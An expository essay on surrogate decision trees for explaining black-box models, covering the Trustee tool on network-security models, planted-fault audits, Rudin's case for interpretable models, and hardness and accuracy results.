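*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presented Trustee, a tool that extracts decision trees from models to help network operators decide whether to trust them. It is meant to identify models that do well in testing for the wrong reasons.

1. Draw 30% of the rows at random, fit a tree to the model's outputs on part of this sample, and test it on the rest.
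2. Add the rows that the tree got wrong to the data again, so that later trees are more likely to get them right. Repeat the first two steps 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
3. Prune this tree to the ten branches that cover the most rows.
4. Do all of this ten times, and return the tree whose outputs agree most, on average, with those of the other nine.

Trustee then reports the tree's branches and the values their features take. An analyst can look for other shortcuts by removing the most important feature, retraining the black box and extracting another tree. Someone who knows the field still has to judge whether a rule makes sense.

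Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to seven published models and suspected a fault in every one.

| Task | Model | Fidelity | Suspected fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect traffic from a virtual private network (VPN) | Neural network | 1.00 | Shortcut |
| Detect Heartbleed attacks | Random forest | 0.99 | Fails on unfamiliar inputs |
| Detect malicious traffic | nPrintML | 0.99 | Accidental correlations |
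| Detect anomalies | Kitsune | 0.99 | Fails on unfamiliar inputs |
| Identify operating systems | nPrintML | 0.99 | May fail on unfamiliar inputs |
| Identify types of connected device | Random forest | 0.99 | Likely shortcut |
| Choose video quality | Pensieve | 0.99 | May fail on unfamiliar inputs |

The VPN detector reads the first 784 bytes of each recording of network traffic, and its developers had reported nearly perfect results. The tree extracted from it has seven nodes, tests only bytes 43, 47 and 49, and matched the detector on every test case. These bytes contain no information about whether a VPN is in use. The recordings of ordinary traffic included an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, which shifted the bytes after it to later positions. Byte 49 was a protocol number in most VPN recordings but part of a machine's hardware address in the others.

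Jacobs and colleagues then tested this explanation by altering the VPN recordings. If the network had followed the tree's rules, it would have misclassified every VPN recording when the three bytes the tree used were changed to resemble ordinary traffic.

| Bytes altered | Network's F1 against the true labels |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
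| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes that the tree used had no effect, so the network did not need them, even though the tree had perfect fidelity on the test cases. Still, the tree helped to expose a real fault by leading the researchers to the right part of the input. The first 64 bytes consist of file information and packet headers, and the network did much worse when the researchers altered them.

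The Heartbleed case is similar. In a Heartbleed attack, a server returns far more data than it should, including private contents of its memory. Before pruning, the tree had 899 nodes, too many to read, so Jacobs and colleagues kept only the top three branches. They report a fidelity of 0.99 without saying whether it is for the full tree or the pruned one. The rule at the root identified an attack by an unusually large packet from the server, which is a sensible sign. After they removed that feature, the most important remaining feature was the total time between the server's packets. In the training data, the attacker had never closed the connection between messages, so these times were unusually long.

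They generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after the server had leaked its data, and the forest detected none of them. The packets were about as large as before, so the rule at the root of the first tree would presumably have flagged these attacks. An operator who relied on that tree would have expected the forest to catch them. They found the weakness by starting from the tree, then removing the feature, inspecting the recordings and generating new attacks.

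nPrintML, the model for malicious traffic, has 4,480 features, most of them single bits from packet headers. Its surrogate tree relied on bits from a counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. The attacks in the data came from a few machines outside the network and the harmless traffic from machines inside it, so the counter separated the two. Jacobs and colleagues removed this counter and other prominent features, retraining the model each time, until only one type of header field was left. The model still had an F1 of 0.990, because the data contained many such accidental differences between attacks and harmless traffic.

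They then tested the original model on traffic from a university campus, using alerts from a standard intrusion detector as labels. Its average F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.282, and it detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. The test showed without a tree that the model failed, but the tree helped to explain one of the failures. It suggested that the model recognised port scans by the absence of a second packet, whereas most port scans on the campus network had a second packet.

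These cases are a good reason to examine security models closely, but a weaker reason to use surrogate trees in particular. All the models were highly accurate on their own data, so their outputs nearly matched the true labels. A tree fitted to those labels would probably have exposed the same shortcuts, because the shortcuts were in the data. When Jacobs and colleagues selected trees by accuracy instead of fidelity, they found no significant difference in size or fidelity, which they attributed mainly to the models' high accuracy.

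Pruning is also more likely to hide rare faults than common ones. Jacobs and colleagues argue that small branches often reflect details that the model has overfitted, and that an analyst can usually ignore them. This is reasonable when looking for a shortcut that affects most of the data. But if a model wrongly lets through one rare kind of attack, the branch that shows this may be among the first to be pruned.

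Trustee's developers acknowledge that their examples do not represent the field and that studies with network operators and security experts have not yet been done. So far, the trees have been read by the developers themselves, who know networks well and had time to inspect the raw recordings.

### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can plant a fault in a model so that they know what a surrogate should find. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* reports a small test of this kind with additive surrogates. The researchers doubled the recorded number of bike rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18, then retrained a neural network on the altered data. The surrogate showed a bump in that range, but also a second bump for "feeling temperature", a feature they had not altered. The two features have a correlation of 0.988, and the researchers concluded that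 additive explanations spread an effect over correlated features. But because they planted the fault in the training data, it is uncertain what the network learned from it. The network may have learned to use both features, in which case the second bump would be correct.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, which Liu and Yang published in November 2026, avoids this problem by adding the faults directly to the models' outputs. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 24 planted flaws. Each copy had one of these faults:

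- It underestimated the risk for a particular group, such as women with a severe type of stroke, by 1 in log-odds, which divides the odds by about 2.7.
- It reversed the effect of an established risk factor, for instance by making older patients appear safer.
- It had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary point, such as age 69.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model, audited each of the 32 models three times. It had access only to their predictions and was not told which models were flawed. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its answers before the first run.

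For each model, the auditor had to provide a surrogate and a list of problems. The surrogates were additive formulas rather than trees, and included some products of two inputs. They had a mean R² of 0.976 and a median of 128 terms, while an analyst's formulas reached 0.959 with 42 terms. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not take in such a long formula at a glance.

The auditor found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it succeeded on 23 of the 24 models. It missed only the weakest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 faults, but they knew the three kinds of fault when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. The auditor, a language model, had no such list, though its prompt named the three kinds of fault to report. Neither result shows how well an auditor would find a fault of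 an unexpected kind.

The language model also reported many other problems. As noted earlier, 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the pre-set test. The language model listed more problems per run for the clean models (17.3 on average) than for the flawed ones (10.0). When it found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. In 11 of those, Liu and Yang's checks did not find the first listed problem in the model, although it may have held for one kind of patient. Someone who didn't already know which models were flawed would have had to check the reported problems.

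The language model found the flaws by querying the models, so the surrogates should not be credited with finding them. Nobody tested whether a person could find the flaws by reading the formulas. A formula can also have a high R² and still omit a flaw. The analyst's formula had essentially the same form as the clean logistic regressions and no terms for the planted subgroups, yet its R² was at least 0.968 for every logistic regression, flawed or clean.

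No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a comparable test, in which people use surrogate trees to look for planted faults. Such a test would also need models without faults, to count false alarms. Some participants should get a tree and others only a query tool or a ranking of features, to show whether the tree helps.

The faults should also vary in size. Suppose a fault makes a lender's model accept every applicant from one postcode, where it would otherwise refuse a fifth of them. If 1% of applicants come from that postcode, the fault changes only 0.2% of the model's outputs. A tree with ten leaves is therefore unlikely to include a split for it, and leaving it out lowers fidelity by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a short script comparing refusal rates by postcode would find no refusals among 100 applicants from that postcode, where about 20 would be normal.

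## If a small tree can match the model, why keep the model?

A lender whose small tree gives the same answers as its random forest could use the tree to make its decisions instead. Rudin (2018) uses this idea to object to surrogate models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original, and any less faithful explanation is wrong for some inputs. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time gives an incorrect explanation in 10% of cases. A user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust the explanations or the model. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start.

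A perfect match makes the model unnecessary only if the tree is small enough to read. A tree with 2,000 leaves that copies a forest exactly is no easier to understand than the forest.

An imperfect match is less damaging than Rudin suggests if the user can query the model. With one query per applicant, a lender can check whether the tree and the model agree, and withhold the tree's explanation from the 10% for whom they differ. But this check compares only outputs, and Rudin considers it a more important problem that a surrogate can match a model while using different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. A surrogate could therefore reproduce the predictions with a rule about race, which would mislead a defendant who read it. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

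A tree with 98% fidelity disagrees with the model on 2% of cases, so replacing the model with the tree lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. The higher the fidelity, the less the lender can gain by keeping the model. Two points may still be worth having, since they amount to 20,000 decisions in a million. A tree that reaches 98% fidelity may also be very large.

### How many leaves does a close match take?

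Suppose a model refuses an applicant exactly when debt, x₁, exceeds income, x₂. Both are scaled from 0 to 1, and applicants are spread evenly over the unit square. The model's boundary is the square's diagonal, which a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate with a staircase.

The staircase tree divides the range of debt, x₁, into k strips of equal width. Within each strip, it tests whether income, x₂, is below the strip's midpoint, and predicts refusal if it is. This takes k − 1 tests on debt and k tests on income, so the tree has 2k leaves.

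In each strip, the step crosses the diagonal at the midpoint. The tree and the model disagree only in the two small right-angled triangles between the step and the diagonal. The short sides of each triangle are 1/(2k) long, so its area is 1/(8k²). With two triangles in each of k strips,

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - 2k \cdot \frac{1}{8k^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{4k}.$$

A fidelity of 95% takes 10 leaves, 99% takes 50, and 99.9% takes 500.

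No other tree of one-feature tests does better with the same number of leaves. Each leaf is a rectangle, so if it contains the stretch of the diagonal from x₁ = a to x₁ = a + l, it also contains the square around that stretch. The diagonal cuts the square in half, so the leaf disagrees with the model on an area of at least l²/2. The lengths l add up to 1 across all the leaves, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. A tree with n leaves therefore disagrees with the model on at least 1/(2n) of applicants, which is what the staircase achieves.

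The surrogate tree needs 50 leaves to reach 99% fidelity, even though the model's rule fits in one short sentence. If the analyst adds a column for debt minus income, a single test matches the model perfectly. A surrogate's size depends on which tests it can use as well as on the model.

Whether a small tree can match the model also depends on the applicants. If they are spread evenly over a narrow band in which debt and income differ by at most 0.01, a tree needs about 2,500 leaves to reach 99% fidelity. If the band shrinks to 0.001, no tree with 50 leaves can match the model on more than about 51% of applicants.

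### When does one depth suffice for every population?

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied this dependence in general. They call a classifier *approximable* by a set of tests if, for every input distribution and every ε above zero, some finite tree of those tests disagrees with it on at most a share ε of inputs. They call it *interpretable* if, at least for small enough ε, the required tree depth has a limit that depends on ε but not on the distribution.

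Bressan and colleagues proved that classifiers fall into only three groups when the tree's tests are simple in a technical sense (finite VC dimension), as thresholds on a fixed list of features are. Some classifiers are not approximable, some are approximable but not interpretable, and for all the rest a single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every ε.

The debt-and-income model illustrates all three. If the tree may test only income, it cannot separate applicants with the same income but different debts, so the model is not approximable. If the tree may test debt and income separately, a finite staircase of splits can approximate the model to within any ε on any population. But for any fixed number of leaves, a population can lie so close to the diagonal that the tree does hardly better than random guessing, so the model is not interpretable. If the tree may test debt minus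 income, a depth of one always suffices.

The proof rules out an intermediate case by combining weak trees into one accurate tree. Suppose that, for every distribution, some tree of depth d does slightly better than a coin toss. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that some mixture of these trees gives more weight to the right answer on every input in a finite set. A majority vote of a fixed number r of trees drawn from the mixture can then give the right answer on each input. Stacking the r trees, each one below the leaves of the one before, gives a single tree of depth at most rd. A sampling argument extends this from finite sets to any distribution.

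A small tree can also match the model more easily when no inputs fall near the model's boundary. If no applicant's debt is within 0.05 of their income, a 20-leaf tree with a staircase boundary matches the model on every applicant, however they are distributed outside that gap. Bressan and colleagues show a similar result for a classifier that picks out the inside of a disk, provided no inputs fall in a thin ring around its edge.

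These results have limited practical relevance. A tree of fixed depth may still be far too deep to read. A model that is not interpretable in this sense may still have a small surrogate with high fidelity on a lender's own applicants, and the lender does not need the tree to work for every conceivable population.

### Exact copies of a forest

In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer look for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as a forest on every possible input. The thresholds in the forest cut the input space into boxes. Within a box, each test in the forest always has the same result, so the forest's vote is constant. An exact copy therefore needs only thresholds that are already in the forest.

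The algorithm works on blocks of neighbouring boxes. A block whose boxes all have the same class needs no test. For any other block, the algorithm tries each possible cut and computes the depth it requires, which is one more than the depth needed for the deeper half. It keeps the cut that requires the least depth and stores the result for reuse. The number of blocks can grow exponentially with the number of features.

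Finding the smallest tree that exactly copies a forest is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of m clauses with three variables each. The proof turns this list into a forest. A small tree for each clause votes "yes" if the clause holds, and another m − 1 trees always vote "no", so the majority is "yes" only if all m clauses hold. If no setting satisfies them all, the smallest exact copy of the forest is a single "no" leaf, and otherwise it is larger. A fast way to find the smallest copy would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Even checking that a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard.

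Vidal and colleagues could still solve the problem exactly for forests of ten trees, each with a depth of at most three. The figures below are leaf counts averaged over ten forests for each data set.

| Data set | All ten trees in the forest | Exact copy with the least depth | Exact copy with the fewest leaves | Least-depth copy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
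| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| FICO credit data | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |

The pruning removed every split that had no training rows on one side. Many of these splits concerned rare or impossible combinations of features, such as a pregnant man. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on all the training rows, but may differ from it elsewhere. Its average accuracy on new cases was 80.3%, compared with 80.4% for the forest.

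On the FICO data, a lender could replace the forest with a tree of about 16 leaves and lose no measurable accuracy. This supports Rudin, especially because Vidal and colleagues chose data sets on which forests did clearly better than an ordinary CART tree. However, the forests were much smaller than usual, and the researchers had reduced each continuous feature to ten levels.

Exact copies of larger forests can be much bigger. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) shows, by stacking the trees as in the proof by Bressan and colleagues, that a forest of ℓ trees with at most s tests each can be copied exactly by a single tree with at most (s + 1)^ℓ − 1 tests. For ten trees with seven tests each, that limit is over a billion. The copies in the table are far below this limit, but the paper also constructs cases in which the smallest forest is exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree.

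When there are finitely many possible inputs, a tree can copy any model exactly by giving each input its own leaf. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, use this to guarantee perfect fidelity for local surrogates of image classifiers. They divide a picture into d segments and let the tree test whether each segment is visible or hidden. There are 2^d versions of the picture, so a tree with 2^d leaves can store the classifier's output for every version, as a lookup table would. Such a tree has 256 leaves for eight segments and over a million for twenty. Sokol and Flach describe it as "extreme overfitting".

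Some models have to be kept because no small tree can match them exactly. If a model's answer depends on whether an odd number of d yes-or-no features are "yes", changing any one feature changes the answer. Every path in an exactly matching tree therefore has to test all d features, so the tree needs 2^d leaves.

Sokol and Flach also offer a weaker guarantee for smaller trees. For each leaf, they choose the version of the picture with the fewest hidden segments and label the leaf with the classifier's output for that version. The tree then matches the classifier exactly on the chosen versions, though not necessarily on others that reach the same leaf.

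### A small tree may exist but be hard to find

Suppose an analyst can query a model f, can draw inputs from P, and knows that some tree with s leaves matches f exactly. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that it is still NP-hard to find a tree with s leaves that matches f to within a certain fixed rate of disagreement.

The proof by Koch and colleagues uses networks of points joined by links. A *vertex cover* is a set of points that touches every link, and finding the smallest one is known to be hard. They turn a network into a function with one yes-or-no input per point. It outputs 1 if the "yes" inputs are exactly the two ends of a link, and 0 otherwise. A padded version of this function has a small tree if the network has a small cover, and needs a large tree if the network needs a large cover. An algorithm that found the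 smallest tree would therefore give the size of the smallest cover. Querying the function does not make the problem easier, because anyone with the list of links can work out the answers without knowing the cover.

The result holds even if the algorithm receives f written out as a decision tree, so seeing inside the model would not remove the difficulty. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, later proved that the problem stays NP-hard even if the tree may be larger than necessary by any constant factor, such as 2 or 100.

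These theorems concern the worst case, and the difficulty of finding a small tree depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. Koch and colleagues note that when all inputs are equally likely, a known algorithm finds small trees in almost polynomial time. In practice, a surrogate's low fidelity does not prove that the model is too complicated for a small tree, because a greedy algorithm may have missed a good one.

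Finding the smallest tree fitted to the labels is also NP-hard, so this difficulty is not a reason to prefer surrogates to models that are readable from the start. Rudin accepts that finding the best readable model is often hard in practice as well as in theory, but argues that specialised algorithms can do it. Her example is CORELS, which finds a provably optimal list of if-then rules and took less than a minute on reoffending data from Broward County, Florida.

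### Understanding the model or replacing it

In 2004, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou pointed out that people extract rules from a neural network either to understand the network or to get good rules for the task. Zhou recommended judging the rules by fidelity and ignoring accuracy in the first case, and doing the reverse in the second.

Explaining a model and replacing it can call for different trees. For the 1,000 borrowers in the earlier example, the surrogate had higher fidelity, but the label tree had higher accuracy. The surrogate is therefore more useful to a lender that wants to know how its model treats applicants. If the lender wants a tree to use in place of the model, the label tree is the better choice, and its lower fidelity does not matter for that purpose.

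Breiman and Shang built their born-again trees to replace the forest, aiming for nearly the same accuracy. A tree extracted for this purpose can be more accurate than one fitted directly to the labels, though in the transit study by Zhao and colleagues the advantage was only about one percentage point.

This reply to Rudin justifies extracting a tree but not keeping the black box. The lender ends up using a readable tree, and the forest was only a step in training it. It no longer matters whether the tree reflects how the forest reached its predictions, because the lender now makes decisions with the tree.

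### Keeping the model

A lender might instead deploy the more accurate model and use an approximate tree to look for faults in it. Replacing the boosted trees in the transit study with their surrogate would have lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, although replacing the heart disease model with TREPAN's tree would have lowered it by less than three.

Rudin objects that the lender then has two models to troubleshoot. This is a real drawback, but someone looking for faults can make do with a less faithful tree than someone who has to explain a refusal. A physician found a suspicious rule in the tree for the diabetes forest, and the researchers could compare it with the patient records. If a lead like this is false, checking it takes some time but does not harm a patient. This defence does not justify giving applicants the tree's rules as reasons, or treating a tree with no visible faults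 as proof that the model has none.

Sometimes the person who needs the explanation has no say in which model is used. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that a company keeps secret. COMPAS is secret, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. A defendant or an outside auditor cannot replace COMPAS with a tree, however closely the tree matches it, and a surrogate may be the best description of COMPAS they can get.

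Rudin suggests that lawmakers could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also suggests a weaker rule, which would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

Enforcing either rule would require a readable model fitted to real outcomes, not a surrogate. On the Broward County data, CORELS produced three rules based on age, sex and prior offences that were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. These three rules are evidence that courts may not need COMPAS, but they don't show how COMPAS works, because CORELS fitted them to arrests and not to COMPAS scores.

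A shorter list of inputs also reduces data-entry errors. If clerks mistype each entry with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Adding a surrogate doesn't reduce these errors, because the model still needs all 130 entries.

### How much accuracy does a small tree give up?

Rudin argues that starting with a readable model, as she advises, usually loses little accuracy on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and payment records. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* gives a reason to expect this. On many tasks, several quite different models perform almost equally well, so an analyst can often choose a simple one, though not necessarily a small tree.

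Recent evidence on the size of the gap is mostly indirect. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods, nine on 137 regression data sets and seven on 79 data sets with two classes. In classification, optimised sparse trees, ordinary greedy trees, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods had largely overlapping scores. An additive model called the explainable boosting machine did slightly better, and only naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, was clearly worse. In regression, the explainable boosting machine came first, and ordinary trees were in the lowest group. Someone predicting default may therefore lose little by choosing a tree over another readable model, but someone predicting the size of insurance claims has reason to consider an additive model. The study included no black boxes, so it does not show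 what either person would lose compared with a forest.

Some older comparisons may overstate the weakness of trees because they used greedy algorithms. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite studies in which the best possible small trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and as much as ten points more accurate on some data sets. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches thoroughly near the root, where a poor choice does the most harm, and more greedily near the leaves. On bike-rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds to find a tree about as good as the one an exact method found in around 1,000 seconds. The experiments also used a black box in another way to get a better tree. They took candidate thresholds from an ensemble, then used SPLIT to fit the tree to the true labels. Babbar and colleagues compared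 trees only with other trees, not with black-box models.

A few sources compare readable models with black boxes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews an older study of 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, in which ensembles were slightly more accurate than trees and rule lists. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat the conventional readable models on nearly all of its data sets. On two of the data sets where it did so, it only matched the black boxes, including the boosted-tree program XGBoost, so they must have beaten the conventional readable models there too. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that single trees become large and cumbersome when there are many features and do not outperform neural networks on very large data sets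 with poorly defined features.

Averages like these can't show how the tree and the model compare in accuracy for a particular lender, but a test on the lender's own held-out borrowers can. Suppose the two agree on 98% of 10,000 borrowers whose outcomes are known. On each of the other 200, exactly one of them is right. If the model is right about 105 and the tree about 95, the model is more accurate by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±0.28 points. The lender can be fairly sure that the model's advantage is less than half a percentage point.

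A lender that owns its model and can read the tree would find it hard to justify keeping the model after a result like this. If the model were 13 points better than the tree, or the tree had 2,000 leaves, the lender would have a good reason to keep the model. Before switching, the lender should run the same test on a tree trained directly on the labels and on an additive model, since either may be a better readable replacement than the surrogate.
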